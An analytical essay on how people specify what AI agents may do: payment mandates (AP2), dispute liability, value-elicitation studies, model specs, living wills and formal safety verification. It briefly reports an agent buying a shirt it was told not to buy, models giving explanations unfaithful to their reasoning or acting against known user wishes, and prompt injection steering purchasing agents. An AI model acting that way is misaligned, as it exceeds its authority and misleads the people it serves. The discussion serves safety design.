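AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text to steer an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious page might still persuade the agent to choose a bad product, but the mandate limits the loss. This protection is weaker if an agent uses the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids reuse but relies mainly on ordinary software around the agent to prevent it. Payment companies may reject the second purchase but don't have to.

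### Where the limits come from

How the agent works out what the user wants is "outside of the scope" of AP2. Before the agent buys something in her absence, the documentation requires only that it repeat back what it thinks she wants. So the protocol depends on her noticing mistakes in what the agent repeats back, which people often fail to do.

In AP2's own examples, the trainers' size appears in the item's ID, which ends in `womens_9_0`, but not in its title. If the trusted surface displayed only the title, the user could unknowingly approve the wrong size.

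The units are also easy to confuse. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. The budget for repeated payments appears to be in dollars. An agent that wrote 50000 in both fields would set a $500 limit on each payment and a $50,000 budget.

In an earlier version of the protocol, described in AP2's *Core Concepts*, a mandate included the agent's understanding of the user's prompt in plain language. Version 0.2 has no standard field for this. Ordinary code couldn't have checked the description, but in a dispute it might have shown that the agent had misunderstood the user.

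### What fits in a mandate?

AP2's standard limits suit wishes about money, sellers and time. These already have agreed notations, and companies can check them at the moment of payment.

| What the user wants | How AP2 can express it |
|---|---|
| Pay at most $200 | A maximum amount |
| Buy only from this shop | A list of allowed merchants |
| Buy within the next hour | An expiry time |
| Pay monthly, and at most $1,000 in total | A frequency and a budget |
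| Get two concert tickets near the stage | A list of every acceptable ticket |
| Get shoes that stay comfortable all day | No direct way |

The concert ticket example comes from AP2's documentation, in which a user wants to be close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. But the standard checkout limits cover only merchants and particular items. To express "near the stage", the agent would have to list the acceptable tickets, perhaps before the seller had released any.

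Companies can add new kinds of limit if they define how software should check them. A ticket seller could define "within 30 metres of the stage", for example. Other sellers would have to reject that limit until their software supported it, so the limit would need a shared vocabulary, as labels for search engines did. A limit on comfort would still be hard to check, because checkout data doesn't include how a shoe feels.

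A mandate can also miss later costs, such as the nightly fee that Harbor House charges at the desk.

### Who needs the evidence?

Fortune (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from her account, the AI company has her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she set. With AP2, the retailer would need a signed mandate before completing the sale.

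Several parties gain from such a record. The shop can show that the customer authorised the sale, the bank that issued the card can distinguish a real purchase from fraud, and the card network has evidence to settle disputes between the two. The user limits her losses by reading a screen and touching a sensor. Under the simple cost-benefit model, this is worthwhile for her, because the agent does the writing and companies are almost certain to act on the result.

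In March 2026, Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent, a system meant to provide this evidence. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of the cardholder's identity, instructions and resulting purchase. Each company sees only the details it needs. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, and Mastercard has a commercial interest in promoting the system, which it is building into its own payment service for agents.

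Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how companies communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. This is verification in the narrow sense, because the proof can show that the user approved a $500 limit but not that the limit matched what she wanted.

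Some limits also need a record that several companies can update. Suppose the Denver traveller's agent buys a $310 flight from one seller and a $250 hotel stay from another. Each payment is under her $500 budget, but together they exceed it. A single wallet company could keep a running total, but if the agent paid from two wallets, neither company would see both payments.

EMVCo writes technical standards for card payments, and six card networks own it, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. On 1 September it published a draft framework for problems of this kind, including cumulative budgets and recurring purchases (EMVCo, 2026). The draft proposes "Intent Services", which companies would use to register, look up and update what a consumer has authorised. Public comments closed on 30 September. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*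 notes that no company has to adopt the proposal yet.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

Now suppose the agent books a $310 flight to Denver that leaves at 5 a.m. It costs less than the $500 limit, is on an allowed airline and has the right dates, but the traveller would never have chosen it. Nobody has forged anything, so who should lose the money?

Current rules often hold the traveller responsible. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* adds that under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, people who give an agent their payment details are generally presumed to have consented, even if the agent goes beyond what they intended.

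She may still be able to pass the loss to the airline. Credit-card customers can dispute a purchase as "not as agreed", and TinyFish expects some people to do this when they dislike what an agent picked. The merchant normally pays unless it wins the dispute or a secure payment method has shifted liability for fraud to the bank. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has instead promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. It isn't clear whether a 5 a.m. flight would count as an error.

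Chargeflow found no US, EU or UK law in force that determines whether an agent's wrong purchase was authorised, though it sells help with disputes and so benefits when merchants worry about them. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* found no field for a mandate's contents in the card networks' public dispute guides, so a carefully written mandate may currently be hard to use as evidence.

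Liability gives companies a reason to collect mandates, but not necessarily precise ones. A broad mandate protects a shop better because it covers more purchases. It also suits the company that provides the agent, since fewer purchases fail and users are interrupted less. The cardholder is the one who benefits from an extra restriction, such as no early flights, but she has to notice that it's missing before she can add it.

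The agent's provider is in the best position to suggest that line. But Chargeflow found no rule that makes the provider liable, so the provider has little financial reason to suggest it beyond keeping customers happy. The result could resemble the email records that met Google's and Yahoo's requirements but contained no instruction to block forged messages. If providers had to share the losses from unsuitable purchases, they would have a stronger reason to ask better questions before drafting a mandate.

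### Are people letting agents pay?

Few consumers seem to be letting agents pay for purchases so far. Visa predicted in December 2025 that millions would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* reported that Visa's chief executive thought people were shopping with AI but not yet handing over control of payments. The chief executive's view is more convincing than the forecast because it was unfavorable to Visa. An executive at the payment company Adyen similarly described the industry as barely off zero, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

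AI agents have made some real card purchases. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed one in March 2026, which they described as Europe's first within a regulated banking framework. TinyFish reports that by July, Visa had live purchases in Europe with more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies, so running them isn't evidence of real use.

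Surveys suggest that many people remain reluctant, although the figures depend on whom the researchers ask and how:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| PYMNTS, consumers | 56% would let agents search and compare products, 37% would let them authorise payments |
| Visa, US consumers | 23% trust generative AI to handle payments, 61% would trust Visa to handle agent payments |
| PSE Consulting, UK shoppers already planning to use AI for holiday shopping | 85% would trust it to order and pay |

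The first result comes from PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa (2026) published the second, and its 61% figure favors the company, which is a reason for caution. TechRound's 85% figure covers people who had already decided to shop with AI, so it doesn't describe the public. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reports European research in which most consumers weren't ready to give an agent control of their money. Even those who are ready may not want to spend time setting limits.

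Software developers have gone much further. They use x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for online services in cryptocurrency. By mid-2025, agents had made only about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Just over a year later, the total had passed 138 million, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). More than 87% were for less than 10 cents, so those small payments add up to roughly $12 million at most.

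These developers put money in the agent's wallet and don't approve each purchase. The agent buys data, computing power or help from another AI model as it works. About 90% of the active wallets in the analysis received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests regular use.

The balance works as a very simple specification. A developer who deposits $20 has capped the agent's spending without filling in any fields. The balance alone doesn't restrict what the agent buys or from whom, but with payments this small, a more detailed mandate may not be worth the trouble.

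## Can people write down their values for a machine?

A wallet balance limits what an agent can spend, but it doesn't record that the Denver traveller values sleep more than time in the city. Researchers have collected value statements like this from hundreds of ordinary people, but they recruited the participants and chose the questions, and either they or a model wrote much of the text.

### Value cards

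In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report a trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, with 500 Americans who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from a person who wanted to know which weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers.

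People usually reply to such questions with goals, rules or slogans, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asked what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It was looking for what the participant pays attention to when making a choice, and it kept only what mattered to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it's open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second consideration counts as a value.

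The result is a value card with a title, a summary and a list. In this format, the Denver traveller's card might read:

```
RESTED COMPANY
Arrive with enough energy to enjoy the people I came to see.

I pay attention to
  HOURS of sleep that the journey leaves me
  EVENINGS when I am awake enough to listen
  CHANCES to slow down instead of fitting more in
```

Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes.

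To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most people who judged a pair of values said yes, the pair became a link in a "moral graph", which also records the situation the judgement applies to. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

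The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links. Suppose one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A. PageRank passes some of A's support on to D, although nobody compared D with B. This can raise the ranking of values held by people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had faced a decision about abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

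Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. But these ratings don't show that the cards were accurate. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under three permission systems that protected them to different degrees. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it.

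Participants endorsed cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers took this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework.

### A constitution by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked people for rules instead of personal values, and used the rules to train a model. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. In pilots without these, people were often confused and proposed things that a chatbot's rules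 couldn't achieve.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This formula gives the smaller group something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95% of A and 30% of B supported a statement, about 72% of all voters would agree with it, but it would score only 0.285, below the cutoff of 0.723. The smaller group could therefore block a rule, but it couldn't get one adopted without the larger group.

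The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers against such instructions, and its choices become training data for the final model. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in maths and language.

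However, the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had studied how closely such models follow any particular principle. The public's principles also included no rule for resolving conflicts between them, so the model had to decide. Some of the principles are so vague that they give almost no guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, single out "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

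### What came of these trials?

Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the public exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The Meaning Alignment Institute moved on to a broader programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value" for aligning institutions as well as AI.

OpenAI has since asked people to write less. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several sensitive questions. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's long document on how its models should behave. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI changed some of the Spec's wording where they disagreed, but didn't ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they meant.

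The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own, which is close to a value annotation. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had to remove entries such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria remained for 986 questions, and many conflicted. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some people wanted arguments for and against, while others wanted a clear, one-sided answer.

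The researchers then cut each list to at most four compatible criteria and tested the shortened lists on new answers. These matched the crowd's overall ranking for 76% of pairs of answers, about the same as the full lists. But they were a poor guide to individuals, predicting their choices only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Would anyone do this without being asked?

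AI companies paid for most of this work. An OpenAI grant funded the first moral graph, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, and Anthropic staff helped run the public constitution. Klingefjord raised $5,550 for the institute's plan to train an open model on similar values, according to *Wise AI*. Survey companies recruited the participants.

Few people would have a reason to write down their values on their own. One card among 500 hardly changes a model, and any improvement benefits everyone who uses it. Grudin found that people stop doing the extra work in this situation. People may still answer if a company asks them. Anthropic (2026) asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, though answering a question is much easier than writing a specification.

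This isn't a serious obstacle for a shared set of values, because a company only needs a sample of the public, and interviewing 500 people for 15 minutes each takes about 125 hours. But a sample of other people can't reveal the traveller's preference for sleep. No company will pay an interviewer to ask her about it, although an agent could ask for very little money.

### Why do AI companies write in prose?

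The longest value statements now come from AI companies, which have staff to write them and can make sure someone acts on them. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and dozens of employees have contributed text. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, several of which contributed to it. Both companies use these documents in training and wrote them almost entirely in ordinary language.

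OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a short list of goals isn't enough. An instruction such as "be helpful and safe" leaves the model to decide what to do when the two conflict, and intelligence alone can't determine which trade-off people would want. If the company writes down the trade-off it chose, the public can object to it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* likewise argues that written principles are easier to debate than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

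Nobody can write rules in advance for every conversation, so the Spec has several layers. A few hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever the user says. Defaults, such as a polite tone, apply until a user or developer changes them. For unclear cases, the Spec lists things to consider, such as whether an action is reversible, and gives pairs of good and bad answers. When someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the good answer is a business plan and the bad one is a series of ethical questions.

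Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as an account of the company's intentions and the thinking behind them, whereas the previous version was a list of separate principles. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule without understanding it may learn the wrong lesson. In its example, a model that must always recommend professional help during emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The constitution still has a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

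OpenAI writes its document mainly for people, so that they can understand and criticise the rules. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, and chose precision over ease of reading. Neither document is machine-checkable, except perhaps for a few rules about format.

### 300,000 difficult requests

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for places where such documents contradict themselves or give too little guidance (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%.

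Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers measured how widely the scores varied. In a diverse set of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced large differences across most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so a test of five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the same Model Spec, is more useful. Three models read the Spec and judged whether each answer complied. One of these judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five failed in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where their answers were similar. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer, and Zhang and colleagues found direct contradictions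 when they read such cases. Poor training could also explain some of these failures.

The judges often disagreed about what the Spec meant. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. The 9.7% comes from majority votes, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. In other cases, very different answers all passed, and the Spec didn't indicate which was best.

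These requests were deliberately hard, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Even among randomly chosen requests, all five models passed 76.1% of the time. OpenAI has since revised the Spec and published its own tests, in which newer models comply more often. It also acknowledges that it can't write down everything that matters. A user with one paragraph of instructions is unlikely to remove ambiguity that a large company with constant feedback can't.

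### What happened with living wills

People have tried something similar in medicine for decades. A living will states which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to decide. Like instructions for an unsupervised agent, it has to guide others in situations its author can't fully foresee, when nobody can ask the author.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed. For one to work, five things have to go right, and they found evidence of trouble at every step:

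| Condition | Evidence from medicine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| People write one | About 18% of Americans had done so | A model can draft it |
| They know what they will want | Almost a third of treatment preferences changed within two years | Still difficult |
| They state it clearly | Forms used vague phrases or covered few situations | A model can ask follow-up questions |
| It reaches the people who decide | Hospitals often didn't have the document | Software can always supply it |
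| Those people understand and follow it | Relatives who had read it predicted the patient's wishes no better | Software can enforce a clear limit, but not a vague wish |

These conditions multiply. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 33% of the time.

More people write living wills now, but most still don't, even though the consequences are serious. Federal law has required US hospitals to tell patients about these documents since the early 1990s. Yadav and colleagues (2017) combined 150 US studies and found that 29% of adults had a living will and 37% had some kind of advance directive, which can also be a form that names someone to make medical decisions for them.

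Later studies are more favourable. Silveira and colleagues (2010) studied older Americans who had needed treatment decisions before they died but could no longer make them. Of those whose living wills asked for limited care, 83% received it, and of those who asked only for comfort care, 97% received that. Some might have received the same care without a living will. Only ten people had asked for every possible treatment, and five of them received it.

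A randomised trial in Melbourne provides stronger evidence. Detering and colleagues (2010) offered some hospital patients aged 80 or over a conversation with a trained facilitator, often with relatives present. Among patients who died within six months, doctors and family knew and followed the wishes of 86% of those offered the conversation, compared with 30% of those who weren't. The trial was small, with 56 deaths, but the difference is large. The help included a discussion and the choice of a decision-maker as well as a document, so the trial doesn't show that a form would work by itself.

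Fagerlin and Schneider recommend naming a trusted person to decide, which takes one line and doesn't require anyone to predict an illness. A user could similarly name someone for her agent to ask when she is asleep or on a plane. The Melbourne trial and the value-card interviews also suggest that people state their wishes better in a conversation than on a form. But neither approach solves the second problem in the table. A traveller who says in January that she would never take an overnight bus may feel differently in March, when it's the only way to reach a friend's wedding.

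### Is a complete statement impossible?

Some researchers argue that no written statement could be enough. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the most modest version of this argument, using economics to compare an AI system's stated goal to an employment contract. Contracts between people usually leave out many situations, perhaps unavoidably, because the parties can't foresee them all and some terms cost too much to write or are impossible to check. If a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and someone puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Custom, common sense and the threat of a lawsuit supply what the contract leaves out.

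The premise is well supported, and the missing hotel fee in the Denver example is a gap of this kind. But writing can still be useful, since people sign contracts despite such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need something like the human ability to connect a short contract with the unwritten rules around it.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much stronger claim, that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the uncertainty about whether an outcome is truly harmful, and I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

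I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty must always remain. The proof sketch has two steps. True harm lies outside the specification, so it must contain information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would contain all of that information, which is a contradiction.

The proof's first step assumes its conclusion. A bus timetable exists outside a phone, but the phone can hold a perfect copy. Suppose the only harm that matters to a traveller is a bill above $500, and a quarter of possible trips cost more than that. Then H(O) is about 0.81 bits, and a rule that checks whether the bill is above $500 removes all of it. The two sides are therefore equal, so the theorem is false in this case.

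The theorem also measures the wrong thing for many safety rules. A rule that forbids an agent from paying for anything prevents overspending, but it scores zero on Young's measure, the worst possible result, because it contains no information about which trips are too expensive. A constraint can prevent harm without defining which actions are harmful, as long as people accept that it will also block some harmless ones.

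Young is right that people disagree about harm. When doctors must choose between one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones, no definition of harm will satisfy everyone. But this is evidence about hard cases in medicine and ethics, and it doesn't prove that every specification has the same problem.

### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues on philosophical rather than mathematical grounds that written principles and learned preferences, though useful, can't by themselves keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. It attributes this to three problems, and argues that each known remedy for one depends on having already solved another.

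The first is Hume's point that facts about what people do never establish what they ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a deep conviction or a passing mood, or may have misread the question. This is a serious problem for a company that wants a model to do what is right for everyone, but it matters much less for a personal specification. The traveller has to show only that $500 is the budget she wants, not that it's morally correct, and software can prompt her to confirm it.

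The second reason is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. If so, no single formula can rank every outcome. A system could keep several goals separate, but as Spizzirri points out, it still has to choose when it acts. People have to make the same choices. Picking an option when neither is clearly better isn't necessarily a failure, and the agent can ask about important decisions. Spizzirri objects that asking about every decision doesn't scale, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this, but the objection is weaker if such conflicts are rare. Klingefjord and colleagues left about 4% of comparisons unresolved, though on only three questions.

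The last reason is the most convincing. AI systems change the world their rules describe, so the words in those rules can stop meaning what their writers intended. "Transparency" might once have meant a clear explanation, but a model can write a clear explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. That explanation satisfies the old meaning but not its purpose. Similarly, a user may consent to something only because an agent has spent months winning her trust.

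Spizzirri argues that even if people revise the document, as countries revise their laws, each revision will go out of date too. Whether this matters depends on what can go wrong before the next revision. If an agent misreads "transparency" in a report, someone can correct the mistake next month, but a later revision won't help if a much more powerful system acts on an outdated rule and nobody can undo the result. The argument is strongest for the highly autonomous systems Spizzirri has in mind, and much weaker for an agent with a spending cap. It also applies to systems that infer preferences from behaviour, so doing without written statements wouldn't avoid the problem.

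### What models know without a formula

A language model has already learned a great deal about what people care about from its training text, so the written statement doesn't have to contain everything. All these arguments are made as if it did. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4 could already give sensible judgements about everyday moral situations, which in his view made specifying human values look easier than some alignment researchers had expected. A model can predict that the owner of a vase wouldn't want it broken, even if nobody has written a formula that mentions vases.

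This is probably why prose constitutions work as well as they do. The word "respectful" would be useless to a program that knew nothing about people, but a model can connect it with millions of examples. The 80% agreement in OpenAI's survey fits this explanation. However, that model had also learned from other data on people's preferences, so the Spec's wording doesn't fully account for the result.

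Critics of Barnett's argument replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, but worried about whether it would act on them. A model may correctly predict that its user would object to an action and still take it.

Klingefjord and colleagues considered leaving the details to the model's own sense of what is "good" or "wise". They thought this could work, but objected that nobody could inspect the values the model was using, and that those values might be average ones or reflect biases in its training data. Even an incomplete written statement helps with the first problem, because people can compare the model's behaviour with it.

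The second problem matters most for individuals. A model can make a good guess about whether most travellers would choose an overnight bus or a Saturday flight. But this traveller may be unusual, and the agent will treat her like most people unless she has said so or it asks.

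## Which safety plans fail if people do not write specifications, and what could replace them?

The evidence so far suggests an argument against any safety plan that depends on specifications:

1. The plan works only if someone supplies correct specifications.
2. The people whose wishes matter won't write them.
3. Nobody else, and no software, can supply them.
4. So the plan will fail.

A plan fails if all three premises are true of it. They rarely are, partly because a "correct" specification can mean one that captures everything the user wants or just one the user would stand by. Capturing everything a traveller wants would be very hard, but a $500 cap that she would stand by is easy to get and still prevents the worst losses.

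| Plan | Premise it can deny | Why | Where the argument still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced permission rules | 2 | People do set rules when software offers a short menu | They mostly choose "ask", which postpones the decision |
| Payment mandates | 3 | An agent drafts the limits and the user only approves them | Wishes that no field covers, and errors she overlooks |
| Formally verified code | 3 | Existing tests and published standards already define much of what software should do | Features that only one customer wants |
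| AI systems with proven safety properties | 2, for narrow limits | Engineers routinely write such limits | Anything that needs a general definition of harm |
| Collected value statements | 2 | A company can pay a few hundred people to answer questions | The wishes of one particular user |

The argument is strongest against proofs that a general-purpose AI system is safe, because such proofs need a definition of harm that holds in situations nobody has seen yet.

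### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 other researchers, sets out the most ambitious plan of this kind. In the basic design, an AI system's output takes effect only after a check that has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the output would affect the world.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
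- The **verifier** is software that proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system design DNA sequences. The world model relates sequences to diseases, and the specification sets the highest acceptable risk of making something dangerous. The verifier rejects any design unless it can show that the risk is below that limit, and the laboratory's equipment makes only the designs that pass.

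Who writes the specification depends on how much it has to cover. The paper ranks specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 2 is a prose document that an AI system interprets, much like the constitutions AI companies write now. At level 3, engineers write narrow limits by hand. At level 5, an AI drafts the parts and people audit each one, and at level 6, people write comprehensive specifications themselves. Ordinary users don't write formulas at any of these levels.

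The sceptic's second premise is false at level 3, because engineers already write such specifications for drones, medical devices and aircraft controls. The paper suggests other limits that would be useful soon, such as DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted area.

Higher levels are much harder. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure of harm might work until a capable system optimises for it and finds actions that score well but still hurt people.

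The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan of n steps that has passed the verifier will then meet the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the allowed chance of failure at each step, is 0.1%, the guaranteed chance of no failure is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees are impossible for most of the threats people worry about, because a proof applies only to a model of the world, and nobody can model human bodies or societies precisely enough.

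The paper's best reply is that an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan reliably only if accurate world models were possible. That may be true, but the system's own model could be one that nobody can read. The paper doubts that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. It proposes to allow for a range of things people might do, and to prove that the system is safe in every case. This seems sound, but the wider the range, the more often the verifier will reject actions that are harmless.

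### What happened to the UK programme

Dalrymple was also the first director of *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which began in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a restriction has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

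Shortly before applications closed, ARIA also cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised models for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It then dropped a planned round of projects on systems in which software controls physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead.

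ARIA's stated reasons for the new plan did not include people refusing to write specifications. But the plan makes specifications more important, because AI will do more of the proving. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. Its list of open problems still includes how to find out what risks the affected public would accept and how to combine conflicting answers.

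For now, specialists supply most of the content. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are designing languages for people to write world models and specifications in, and for AI systems to use later. One team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on mathematical models. The second premise doesn't apply to interviews like these, because the people with the knowledge only have to talk.

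### Can the top-level specification leave people out?

Even if specialists could write down human values, there is a practical reason to keep them out of a proof. A more complex specification makes the code and the proof more complex too, because the code has to handle every case the specification mentions and the proof has to cover both the specification and the code. If a specification has 20 concerns and any two can interact, the proof may have to cover 190 pairs.

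Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving something simpler about a larger system. Suppose they want to prove that a garage door opens only for the right key. If they verify only the program, they have to trust a long definition of the programming language it uses. If they also verify the compiler and the processor, they no longer have to trust that definition, because a mistake in it will either make the proof fail or have no effect on the door.

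Perhaps human values could also become an internal detail of an AI system. The system could build elaborate models of people and prove that these models help it reach some simpler goal, so nobody would need to check the models themselves.

It is hard to find a simple goal that still protects people. Everyone knows what a garage door should do, but when an agent books a trip, the traveller's wishes are the goal, so they can't be an internal detail. The approach looks more promising for containing AI systems, because a useful property such as "no data leaves this network" can be stated without a theory of human values.

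### Predicting what the user would allow

Most agents won't come with proofs about their behavior, so their designers need other ways to do without written rules. One is to predict the user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant. For each task, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number, with the tools it was using. OpenAI's o3-mini then predicted their other decisions from what they had said about themselves, their earlier decisions, and the choices of similar participants.

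| Earlier tasks the model could learn from | Correct predictions | Refusals it wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Giving the model a few past decisions clearly helps. But about 69% of the answers in this test were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have scored slightly higher than the model with no history. That program would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private, so the last column matters more for safety. Even with the full history, the model would have shared about one in seven of the items that participants said it should never share.

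The researchers made it more reliable by having it decide only when it was very confident. Then 94.4% of its decisions were right, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user.

The test was also easier than real use, because it left out every answer that included "ask me next time". Participants gave such answers for more than half of the data their tasks needed. The model therefore never had to predict cases where people hadn't made up their minds.

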